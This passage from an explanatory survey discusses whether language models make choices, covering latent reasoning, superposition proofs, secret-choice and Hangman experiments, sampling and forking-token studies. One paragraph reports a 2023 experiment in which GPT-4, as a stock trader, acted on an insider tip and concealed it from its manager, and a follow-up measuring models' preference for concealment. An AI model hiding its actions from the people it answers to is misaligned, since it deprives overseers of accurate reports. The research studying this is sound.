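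A vector could carry both branches in a single run. The simplest way is to average the two embeddings in proportion to their probabilities:

$$m = 0.6\,e(\text{Paris}) + 0.4\,e(\text{Rome}).$$

Soft Thinking methods feed mixtures like this back into the network. A hidden state in Coconut doesn't have to be an average of embeddings, but the mixture is the easiest case to analyze.

It's tempting to think of the mixture as 60% of a Paris run and 40% of a Rome run happening side by side. If $f$ is the rest of the computation, that would require

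$$f\big(0.6\,e(\text{Paris}) + 0.4\,e(\text{Rome})\big) = 0.6\,f(e(\text{Paris})) + 0.4\,f(e(\text{Rome})),$$

which holds in general only if $f$ is linear. Neural networks aren't. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) accordingly describes Soft Thinking as an approximation that treats the network as linear at every step, in place of a sum over all the chains the model might have written.

Applying $f$ to a mixture can give a very different result from applying it to each branch and averaging the outputs. Let Paris be the vector (1, 0) and Rome (0, 1), with a mixture of (0.6, 0.4). Suppose $f$ replaces each number with 1 if it reaches a threshold and with 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the separate branches give (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted average is (0.6, 0.4). The mixture gives (1, 0), the same output as Paris alone, so Rome is eliminated although no token was selected. With a threshold of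 0.1, the mixture gives (1, 1), which keeps both cities but loses their relative weights.

Whether a network keeps following two branches held in one vector therefore depends on its weights. Ordinary models don't seem well suited to this. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that under Soft Thinking they mostly continue the branch of the most probable token.

### Searching a graph by superposition

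Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, designed weights that do keep the branches alive. Their task is the flight puzzle in general form. The prompt gives a directed graph with $n$ vertices, a starting vertex and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable. Let $V_c$ be the set of vertices reachable in at most $c$ steps, and let $u_v$ be the embedding of vertex $v$. Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can produce, as its $c$-th continuous thought,

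$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

In the flight puzzle, the process starts from London. The first thought contains London, Paris and Rome in equal parts, the second adds Oslo and Cairo, and the third adds Lima. The network gets from one thought to the next as follows:

1. The first layer copies the departure and arrival city of each flight to a marker that follows the flight in the prompt.
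2. The second layer compares the current thought with each departure city. Where they match, it adds the arrival city to the thought.
3. A filter removes every city whose weight is below a small threshold and gives the rest equal weight. This is the operation with the low threshold from the example above. It's needed because the attention mechanism always leaves faint traces of irrelevant cities.
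4. After the last thought, an answer marker compares the vector with the two candidates, and the network outputs the one with the stronger signal.

The number of continuous thoughts needed is about the diameter $D$ of the graph, which is the number of steps in its longest shortest route. For a transformer of fixed depth that reasons in text, the best result Zhu and colleagues could cite uses on the order of $n^2$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of points in the graph. With 1,000 cities and no shortest route longer than ten flights, that is roughly ten thoughts compared with about a million tokens. The limit on how much information a token can carry helps explain the gap, because recording which of 1,000 cities are reachable can take 1,000 bits, far more than one token holds.

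However, researchers know only that written reasoning can succeed in $n^2$ steps. Zhu and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that shorter chains must fail. *MUX* (2026), which proves that its own latent method can also search all branches in parallel, cites the result as showing that discrete reasoning "requires" that many steps, which is a stronger claim than Zhu and colleagues proved. A written chain that happened to go "Rome, Cairo, Lima" would need just three tokens, so the steps that superposition saves are those a written chain would take on wrong turns.

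The construction also requires all the embeddings to be perpendicular to one another, so that they stay distinguishable when several are added together. This takes at least one dimension per vocabulary entry, and the network uses three such blocks of dimensions. Qwen's vocabulary would therefore need about 745,000 dimensions, compared with the model's actual 5,120. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular vectors would fit into a smaller space, but their theorem assumes exactly perpendicular ones.

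This network doesn't choose between Paris and Rome. Paris is a dead end, yet it has the same weight as Rome in every thought, and the network makes a selection only when it outputs "Lima". *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows how continuous tokens can track several written chains in parallel. When Zhu and colleagues trained a real two-layer model on such problems, it reached nearly perfect accuracy, compared with about 75% for a model of the same size that reasoned in writing. But its thoughts gave extra weight to vertices on the correct route, so it didn't treat the options equally. Researchers disagree about how far trained models keep alternatives open at all.

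### Where random draws help

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) prove some results that favor chain of thought and others that favor latent thought. Their latent models include Coconut and the looped transformer, which passes the hidden states of the whole sequence through the same layers repeatedly.

The results in favor of latent reasoning concern work that can run in parallel. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a system that adds pairs in parallel needs only ten rounds. A written chain records one result per step, so in Xu and Sato's construction its length grows with the number of operations. A latent vector can hold all the results of a round at once, so the number of steps grows with the number of rounds. However, the latent network's size grows with the number of operations. Xu and Sato also prove that, for step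 counts that are powers of $\log n$, latent models solve strictly more yes-or-no problems than written chains do. That theorem relies on the standard but unproven assumption that deeper parallel circuits are more powerful than shallower ones.

The results in favor of written reasoning concern approximate counting. Suppose we want to estimate how many settings of 100 switches satisfy at least one of a list of conditions. There are $2^{100}$ settings, too many to check, but a randomized algorithm can get a good estimate from a well-designed sample. In a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS, the user sets a margin of error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the estimate must be within 1% of the true count with probability at least 99.9%. The running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the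 input, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. An FPTAS is the deterministic equivalent, and its estimate is always within the margin of error.

Xu and Sato assume that, among counting problems where fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, some have a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) but no deterministic one (FPTAS). Under this assumption, a written chain with polynomially many sampled tokens can approximate some counts that no latent phase with polynomially many steps can. Sampled tokens can serve as coin tosses, so a written chain can imitate any efficient randomized algorithm. A latent phase has no coin tosses, so a deterministic computer can imitate it. If a latent phase could approximate these counts, that imitation would be an FPTAS, which the assumption rules out.

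The advantage comes from randomness rather than from the tokens. A chain written with greedy decoding loses it, and a latent phase could in principle gain it from a long string of random digits in the prompt. The random draws in these algorithms also aren't much like choices, because a sampling algorithm's estimate is reliable only insofar as a different set of draws would have led to nearly the same number.

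Xu and Sato's assumption is also open to doubt. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that randomized algorithms can solve efficiently with a small chance of error, and P is the class that deterministic algorithms can solve efficiently. Many complexity theorists expect the two to be equal. Goldreich's *In a World of P=BPP* shows that if they are equal when extended to problems with restricted inputs, every FPRAS can be turned into an FPTAS. The assumption would then be false, and the proof of the advantage in counting would no longer work.

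The same would apply to their companion theorem, about drawing solutions at random. Xu and Sato prove it by expressing the probability of each answer token as a ratio of counts. If deterministic algorithms can approximate the counts, a latent phase can work out the probabilities, and the model can then make the random draws by sampling the answer tokens, which Xu and Sato allow. Those draws would still be necessary because, as Goldreich notes, no deterministic algorithm can toss a coin even if BPP equals P.

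Small experiments fit the theorems. Xu and Sato trained looped transformers because they were easier to train than Coconut. When the task was to combine a sequence of 64 permutations, the looped model reached 100% accuracy with six iterations, while the written chain failed with 16 steps and succeeded with 32. When the task was to color a graph at random, the written chain spread its answers more evenly over the valid colorings. One result also suggests caution about the $n^2$ figure for graph search: written chains of 64 steps solved connectivity problems with 32 vertices perfectly, although $32^2$ is 1,024. (Those graphs were undirected, which makes the problem easier.)

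### The Symbolic Index

Zou and colleagues propose a measure of how committed a model is at each step. Their Symbolic Index is the probability of the most likely token,

$$I_S = \max_u p(u \mid h, x),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $x$ is the prompt. At the first stop in the flight puzzle, it is 0.6. Their central claim is that a high index helps a model carry out calculations and a low one helps it explore.

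The argument about calculation starts from the gap $\Delta$ between the two highest scores before the softmax. Zou and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \ge \log \frac{I_S}{1 - I_S}.$$

The gap is at least 0.41 for an index of 0.6 and at least 4.6 for an index of 0.99. Greedy decoding discards any noise too small to close this gap, whereas a latent phase carries it over. Suppose each latent step adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, and the network stretches differences between hidden states by a factor of at most $L$ per step. The expected squared error after $M$ steps is then at most

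$$d\sigma^2\, \frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2} \qquad (L \ne 1).$$

Zou and colleagues state this as an equality, but their proof gives only an upper bound. After six steps with $L = 1.2$, the bound is 18 times the error from a single step. With $L = 0.5$, it is only 1.33 times that error, because each step shrinks the error carried over from earlier steps. So latent reasoning can accumulate errors, but does not necessarily do so.

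Their theorem on the robustness of written chains covers only greedy decoding. When a model samples, certainty matters for a simpler reason. If a calculation takes 25 tokens and the correct token has a probability of 0.99 each time, sampling gets all of them right in about 78% of runs. At 0.6, it does so in about three runs in a million. Greedy decoding would get every token right in both cases, because it always picks the most probable token.

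For exploration, Zou and colleagues take as their ideal a model that gives each of $B$ valid options the same probability. They measure the distance from this ideal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfectly even split and grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches zero. The trade-off theorem puts a floor under that distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \ge -\log B - \frac{1}{B}\left[\log I_S + (B-1)\log\frac{1 - I_S}{B-1}\right].$$

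This is the version proved in the paper's appendix. The main text gives a different formula, which fails for ten options and an index of 0.5. With two options, the floor is 0 for an index of 0.5, 0.02 for 0.6 and 1.61 for 0.99.

In the flight puzzle, a model that gave Paris a probability of 0.99 would try Rome first in one run out of a hundred. Early certainty hurts in this puzzle because the model finds the evidence against Paris, the dead end in Oslo, only after going that way. In arithmetic there is usually one correct next digit, and continuing to consider a wrong one has no benefit.

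The inequality holds for any probability distribution, so the interesting claims depend on the assumptions around it. An even split is a poor ideal if the prompt contains evidence for Rome. Zou and colleagues also assume that written reasoning produces sharply peaked probabilities, on the grounds that models learn it from single correct chains. For Coconut, they derive a limit on certainty by treating its training as a compression problem and assuming a particular curve for how much a hidden state can predict. The last step works only when there are two options. They therefore largely build the contrast between committed tokens and uncommitted vectors into their assumptions.

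The accuracy figures that Zou and colleagues cite fit the contrast. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, written reasoning scored 42.9% and Coconut 34.1%. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories that requires search, written reasoning scored 77.5% and Coconut 97.0%. The evidence that the index explains this is weaker, because the plots of Coconut's index show only one problem from each set. Zou and colleagues also infer from the low values on the math problem that the gap between the top two token scores was small, which doesn't follow. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and 700 others have 0.001 each, the index is low but the gap is 5.7.

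The index $I_S$ describes how confident the network is before a selection, if there is one. It doesn't measure commitment in the causal sense, either. A token drawn at a probability of 0.4 excludes the alternatives as completely as one drawn at 0.99. A model can also have a high index during a latent phase without excluding anything, since Coconut passes on the whole vector and a later step may still use what it contains about Rome.

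### Existence proofs and trained models

Zhu and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyzes how training on the same graph problem could produce superposition. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) calls graph reachability a natural toy problem but says that Coconut's benefits appear confined to a benchmark designed for it. The proofs about written reasoning also establish only that suitable weights exist. A chain of sampled tokens can imitate any efficient randomized algorithm, but a model asked to estimate the number of colorings of a graph may just guess.

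The proofs also don't depend on any definition of choice. Zhu and colleagues write that discrete reasoning must "choose" a single path, but replacing "choose" with "output" would not change the mathematics. Xu and Sato cite an earlier proof that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic written chain in the same number of iterations. So for any greedy model that writes intermediate steps such as "Rome, Cairo, Lima", there is a possible latent model that matches its answer to every prompt without writing any steps. If choice is a matter of outward behavior, either both models choose or neither does. But if it depends on how a system settles on an option, researchers need to look inside particular trained models, because two networks can compute the same function and still settle in different ways.

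## Experiments on secret choices and on outputs the model did not prefer

Suppose a user shows a chatbot ten numbered options and asks it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The chatbot replies "DONE". After a few more questions, the user asks which option it chose, and it answers "7". If a person did this, we'd assume they had settled on 7 before saying "DONE". That assumption conflicts with how a language model's ordinary loop works.

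### Identical transcripts give identical states

The hidden states of an ordinary language model depend only on the tokens in its context. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, express this as

$$\mathrm{State}_t = f(X_1, \ldots, X_t),$$

where $X_1$ to $X_t$ are the tokens so far. Imagine that a thousand users send exactly the same request. All their transcripts now end in "DONE", so the network is in the same state in all thousand conversations (rounding aside). If the model later answers "7" to some users and "3" to others, the conversations must have diverged after "DONE", for example when the sampler drew the digit. No choice particular to one conversation could have existed before then.

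Because the prompt dictates the one-word reply "DONE", the reply can't encode a number. If the model could phrase its acknowledgment freely, the wording would vary between runs and could in principle encode one.

Jahrens and Martinetz demonstrate the point with rock-paper-scissors. They took a conversation in which ChatGPT-4 said that it had made its choice, and sampled three continuations, which revealed different choices. Fixing the sampler's seed would make the answer repeatable, but they argue that it still wouldn't be a stored choice, because a trivial rewording of the question could change it. A person who had already chosen rock would give the same answer to both wordings.

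Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already described a similar test using twenty questions. When the user gives up and asks for the secret object, the model names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues note that the problem is easy to fix, since the model could record an object in a monologue hidden from the user.

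Adding a Coconut-style latent phase before "DONE" wouldn't fix it, since all thousand users would get the same continuous thoughts.

### Putting the choice into the context

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly select one of ten numbers and had a second model ask yes/no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had selected, which kept this question out of the main game. GPT-4o changed its answer at 43% of turns, even though a judge model found no contradictions in its replies to the yes/no questions. With every model, the answer changed at least once in almost every dialogue. They interpret the changing answers as changing beliefs and conclude that the models' hidden goals drift.

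Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes instead that the models never had a hidden target. Each question and answer adds tokens to the context, and the copied conversation shows only which number the model favors at that point. Shkolnikov calls the error of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the commitment already existed "deferred commitment".

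To test this, Shkolnikov ran the "DONE" game on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B (from Google) and Qwen 3.6 27B. Software wrote the "DONE" into the transcript, along with answers to five yes/no questions. At several points it saved the network's state and asked which option the model had chosen, reading the probabilities of the ten digits directly instead of sampling one. There were three main versions of the game:

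- When the context contained only the request and "DONE", the answers were spread over the ten options.
- When the instructions also said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models put about 99.9% of the probability on 8. Asked for the two-digit value listed beside the option, both models gave the right one in all 160 cases.
- When the sampler drew an option and the software added it to the transcript, the models favored that same option later in about 99% of branches.

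The second version is mostly a reading test, since the answer is in the instructions. It's still a useful control because it shows that the models understood the game and could keep track of a choice over several questions. The drift that Luo and colleagues reported also fell to essentially zero there. In the first version, consistency requires some drift. Two of the five scripted questions narrowed the possibilities from ten options to option 8 alone, so a player with no secret who had first said "3" would have to change the answer.

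The third version is closest to the ordinary loop. Two runs are identical until the draw, when one gets "3" and the other "7". From then on, each run reports its own number. So the draw creates a causal commitment that didn't exist before, as "Paris" does in the city example.

However, the models followed an option that someone else had assigned about as reliably as one they had sampled. (The two figures come from different set-ups, so the gap of roughly one percentage point means little.) So this experiment gives no evidence that the models own their choices in the way Bratman's planners own their plans.

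Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. Their explanations matched whichever option was in the transcript. If the instructions had supplied a reason, such as 8 being even, the models repeated it. But they also gave reasons for options that the sampler had drawn at random, so a fluent explanation isn't good evidence of what caused the selection.

### Why a chatbot can't host Hangman

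In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter. The other player guesses letters, and the host reveals where each one occurs. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn the argument about identical transcripts into a theorem about games like this. They call an agent "public-only" if its replies depend only on the visible conversation:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t).$$

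$H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $x_t$ is the user's new message, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible reply $y_t$. According to the theorem, a public-only agent can't guarantee both that every reply is correct for one fixed secret word and that the transcript leaves more than one word possible until the guesses narrow the options to one.

The idea of the proof is easy to see with two six-letter words:

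1. The board shows six blanks and the player hasn't guessed yet, so the secret could be GALAXY or JUNGLE.
2. The player guesses A. If the secret is GALAXY, the host has to reveal two As. If it's JUNGLE, the host has to say that there are none.
3. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a public-only host has the same probabilities for its reply in both cases.
4. One set of probabilities can't make the first reply certain and also make the second reply certain.

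Random replies don't get around this, because the odds would also be the same in both cases.

But the proof assumes that the same transcript could occur with either word as the secret, and the formal definitions don't require that. A program that used PLANET in every game would be public-only. It would never contradict itself, and the transcript would leave other words possible until the guesses ruled them out. So the theorem excludes secrets that vary between games with identical transcripts, but not a secret that is the same every time.

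Baldelli and colleagues then tested real models with forked dialogues. A simple program guessed letters for four turns, and then the software made copies of the conversation. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, it asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five words fit the board, and one of them was the word the model had revealed. To pass, a model had to say yes to that word and no to the other four, without having given the word away earlier. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each type of agent passed.

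| What the agent could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Four existing memory systems (range) | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The existing memory systems failed because they store and retrieve what appeared in the conversation, and the secret never appeared there. The private notes worked because they included the secret word, typically along with the guessed letters and remaining lives, usually in under 100 tokens. The user can't see these notes, but they are ordinary tokens in the network's context, like "index 8" in Shkolnikov's experiment.

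Notes weren't always enough in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness while a program asked about symptoms. They raised the pass rate of GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 96%, but that of Qwen3 32B only from 12% to 18%. The models also had to save the secret reliably. Qwen3 32B passed 92% of the Hangman games when a fixed routine updated its notes, but only 12% when it chose whether to update them itself.

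The forked test is better evidence than contradictions in a long game, which can have other causes. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. The model answered all 250 without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stored secret. But when they told the model its object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so a missing secret can't explain most of the failures.

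Commercial chatbots have also failed at Hangman by making a choice and then losing it. Baldelli and colleagues played against Gemini 3 in November 2025 and could see summaries of its reasoning. It chose GALAXY in the first turn. When the user guessed A, the secret word in its new reasoning was JUNGLE, and it answered that there was no A. Gemini had written down a choice, unlike the model in the "DONE" game, but the interface discarded the reasoning between turns.

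Developers can now avoid this with some models. OpenAI offers a setting that carries the available reasoning from earlier turns into the next one, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude models. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning isn't a public-only agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### A leaning that every run shares

Real models behave somewhat like the fictional program that always played PLANET. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" more often than any other word, while GPT-OSS 20B favored "python".

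Huang and colleagues found a similar leaning with numbers. Their test relies on the fact that a player who has one number in mind, and is honest, will say yes to exactly one of the questions "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on up to 10. So if each question comes up in a separate set of games, the probabilities of a yes should satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“Is it } i\text{?”}) = 1.$$

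Huang and colleagues tested 17 models, with 200 games for each number. Most models had a sum close to 0 because they answered no to nearly everything. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, which looks like a pass. It answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of games, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. When they lowered the temperature to 0.1, the sum was 0.985, with 7 alone contributing 0.895.

A model with no secret can therefore pass this test by leaning strongly toward 7. It can also pass by luck. The same version of GPT-4o had a sum of 2.18 when it had only three numbers to choose from. A sum near 1 is thus weak evidence that a model is honestly reporting a secret choice, although a sum far from 1 is evidence that it isn't.

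The same limit applies to the "DONE" game and to the proof about Hangman. Both compare runs that share a transcript, so they can only rule out a hidden choice that differs between those runs. If the network already favors 7 when it writes "DONE", it does so in all thousand conversations, and comparing them won't reveal it. The spread of answers in Shkolnikov's experiment counts against a strong leaning toward one option, but only after the model has also read the question. Finding out what the network favored earlier requires measuring its activations.

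Whether a shared leaning counts as a choice depends on the definition. Jahrens and Martinetz exclude it from what they call "thought", along with reflexes and personal biases, because it follows from the visible input. That makes sense for a secret in a guessing game, since a host who always picks the same word spoils the game. But it seems too strong to require that no choice follow from the visible input. A deterministic chess program always plays the same move in the same position, and we don't usually conclude that it hasn't settled on a move.

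### When the sampler overrides the ranking

Shkolnikov's second experiment used questions with a correct answer to look at cases where sampling picks a token the model ranked lower. The model read a twenty-line equipment log, then answered questions such as whether the log recorded more than five warnings. Counting is hard enough for a model that it often gives the wrong answer some probability. Shkolnikov recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before sampling an answer.

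The models sometimes gave the false answer even though they had ranked the true one higher. This could happen only where the sampler's filters left the false answer available, which was the case in 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. With top-p set to 0.95, for example, a true answer with a probability of 0.96 leaves nothing else to draw. In the states where the false answer was available, about one sampled answer in five was false. If that rate held for each model, false answers would make up about 5% of Gemma's answers overall and 1% of Qwen's. (The model may have ranked the false answer first in some of these states, so not all of the errors necessarily came from the draw.)

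As a control, Shkolnikov let an external random selector, which had no access to the log or the model's probabilities, choose between "Yes" and "No" in the same states. It gave the false answer about 53% of the time, roughly what chance would produce, although the model preferred the true answer in most of those states. Someone who saw only the transcripts would see a model making false statements about a log it could read, and might look for a motive.

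Shkolnikov calls this error "selection misattribution" and argues that it affects research on deception. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4 played a stock trader that acted on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers sampled its replies at a temperature of 0.9, so a single false report doesn't show that the model ranked concealment above honesty. But sampling doesn't explain every misleading output. In Shkolnikov's version of the scenario, the models' preference for concealment, measured before sampling, was higher when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

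"Preference" may be too strong a word for how the network ranks two tokens, especially on a counting question, where the ranking looks more like a belief. Either way, a "No" that the network ranked below "Yes" isn't a choice by Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition, though it is as much a causal commitment as a true "Yes" would have been.

### Choosing the odds

In some games a predictable player loses, so a good player has to decide on odds and then randomize. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether six models could do this in a version of matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match the other player, Column, who chooses Left or Right and wants to avoid a match. Foster multiplied Row's prize for matching on Top by $k$, which was 2, 4 or 8.

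A larger prize makes Top more tempting, but Row should still play it only half the time. If Row plays Top with probability $p$, Column's expected prizes, in units of the base prize, are

$$\text{Left: } p + 2(1-p), \qquad \text{Right: } 2p + (1-p).$$

These are equal only when $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and for any other $p$ Column can gain by always playing the better side. The value of $k$ doesn't appear because it affects only Row's prizes.

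With reasoning turned on and $k = 8$, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies, as did 96% of people in an earlier experiment. In a sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B calculated the equilibrium every time but still argued for a single action. Gemma wrote in one reply that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

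The many random draws in the reasoning didn't supply the missing randomness, because they rarely affected the model's final action. The same thing happened when Foster removed the opponent and told the models which odds to use. When the odds were unequal, Gemma and Qwen each took the likelier option in all 3,840 replies that followed reasoning.

A tool that returned random numbers mostly solved this second problem. For every model, the average gap between the requested and actual frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. But in the game, the models also had to decide whether to use the tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium, while Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions at the two higher prizes. An opponent who knew the models' habits could still have profited against four of the six. Like Shao's couple who toss a coin to choose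 a holiday, a model that uses a random number to decide has already settled on deciding that way, and these models differed in how often they did so.

At $k = 2$, the game is symmetrical and Row has no reason to favor either action. In all 1,440 replies, Gemma chose the action listed first in the prompt, and the other five models did so at least 96% of the time. The models were following a fixed rule, like Pettigrew's shopper who always takes the left-hand can. Because Foster listed each action first equally often, the totals still came out close to 50% for Top, as they would for a player tossing a fair coin.

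## Experiments that show, hide or swap a token already written

Once "Paris" is in the context, "Rome" can't replace it, but "Paris" may affect the model's final answer a lot or very little. If a model in the flight puzzle starts with "Paris", then backtracks from the dead end and answers "Lima", the word only added a few tokens. If the model answers "Tokyo" instead, the word may have decided the outcome. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing or hiding a written token and rerunning everything after it.

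### Resampling from one token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2025), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method for this called Forking Paths Analysis:

1. The model answers a question with a written chain of thought, which serves as the base path.
2. At each position $t$, the researchers list up to ten tokens that could have come next, each with a probability of at least 5%.
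3. They put each of these tokens, $w$, at position $t$ and sample 30 continuations.
4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.

The result is an outcome distribution $o_{t,w}$, which gives the share of each final answer when token $w$ is at position $t$. A forking token is one whose replacement sharply changes this distribution. In the flight puzzle, if 28 of 30 continuations from "Rome" and 27 of 30 from "Paris" end in "Lima", the first stop isn't a fork.

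Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. One question asked the model to identify an actress. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The base path then named Mia Sara as the American actress born on June 19, 1972, which is false, and the continuations abruptly converged on "Mia Sara". Continuations with "Robin" at the same position had completely different outcomes.

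Some forks occurred at tokens with no obvious bearing on the answer. In a math problem about weekly consumption, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by". The correct answer was 21. The parenthesis is a causal commitment, but it's hard to see it as a choice between two dollar amounts, so a token's effect on the outcome is poor evidence that selecting it was a decision about that outcome.

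*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) offers a possible reason for such forks. With greedy decoding, a small Llama model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its calculation. When the researchers weakened the model's general bias toward frequent tokens, it wrote "invited" instead and counted the host. The model had apparently written the comma partly because commas are common. The researchers present this and two similar cases only as illustrations.

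Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a base path is to reach its end without a major change of direction. At each position, they added up the probabilities of the tokens that would have shifted the outcome distribution by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$h(t) = \sum_{w:\; d(o_{t,w},\, o_{t,w^*}) > \varepsilon} p(w \mid x_{<t}), \qquad S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - h(t)\big).$$

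Here $w^*$ is the token on the base path, $d$ is the straight-line distance between two distributions, and $S(T)$ is the survival rate at the end of a text of $T$ tokens. Small risks add up, so twenty positions with a hazard $h(t)$ of 8% each leave a survival rate of only 19%.

For most questions, the survival rate was below 20% at every threshold under 0.9. With two possible answers, a distance of 0.9 means about 64 percentage points of probability moved from one answer to the other. However, the researchers weighted each continuation by its probability, so a few very likely continuations could dominate a distribution and exaggerate the shifts. GPT-3.5 also predates models trained to check and revise their reasoning.

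### Forks that are only differences in wording

Repeated resampling uses about a million tokens per question. Looking for positions where the model is uncertain takes less compute. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls tokens generated with high entropy "forking tokens" and sets the cutoff at 0.672, the 80th percentile of entropy across a million sampled tokens.

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, point out that high-entropy positions include some where the alternatives mean nearly the same thing. If a model is evenly split between "company" and "company's", the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), but both tokens may lead to the same answer. Their method starts with the highest-entropy positions, substitutes other likely tokens and samples several continuations from each substitute. A position counts as a fork only if at least one substitute leads to a different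 final answer in more than a set share of its continuations.

They used this to study models that judge whether two figures in financial documents refer to the same fact. In a model first trained on human-written reasoning for the task, forks often fell on words that express the judgment itself, such as "different" and "not". Models trained in other ways forked more often at "but", "if" and "because". Training can therefore affect whether a fork falls on the judgment or on a connecting word.

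Single tokens may also be too small a unit to study. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard math problems. They ran 100 continuations from each point and counted only replacement sentences with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, affected the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did.

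The ranking changed when they stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, with calculations now having the largest effect. This is probably because a calculation changes the answer the model can give at that point, but once a plan is in the context, the model would probably have done the calculation anyway. Similarly, a decision to go to Paris explains more about a trip than the flight search that follows.

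### A first answer, visible or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether models stick with an answer when they get an explicit opportunity to change it. In the first turn, a model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the two answers as a measure of confidence. In the second turn, the model received advice attributed to another language model and gave a final answer. The second prompt varied in three ways:

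- The model's first answer was either visible or replaced with "xx".
- The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.
- The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

The researchers made up the adviser, which let them set its answer and accuracy freely. They tested Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations, at a temperature of 1.0.

Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call both figures rates of "change of mind". That label is misleading for the hidden condition because there, as in the "DONE" game, the model has no earlier answer to revise.

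The effect was clearest when the advice was blank. When the first answer was hidden, the averages imply that the second answer differed from it about 12% of the time, because of random sampling and the changed wording of the prompt. When the first answer was visible, the two never differed. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it added no new information about the city.

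Three other models showed the same pattern. Showing the earlier answer reduced the rate of changed answers by 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice, so the researchers didn't analyze it further.

The models sometimes changed an answer they could see. When the advice disagreed, Gemma 3 12B changed a visible answer 39.2% of the time and a hidden one 85.0% of the time. With its first answer hidden, it also overreacted to disagreement, moving its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. When the advice was blank, GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of visible answers, compared with 35.2% of hidden ones. But when the advice disagreed, it changed visible answers almost as often as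 hidden ones (83.8% and 87.9%).

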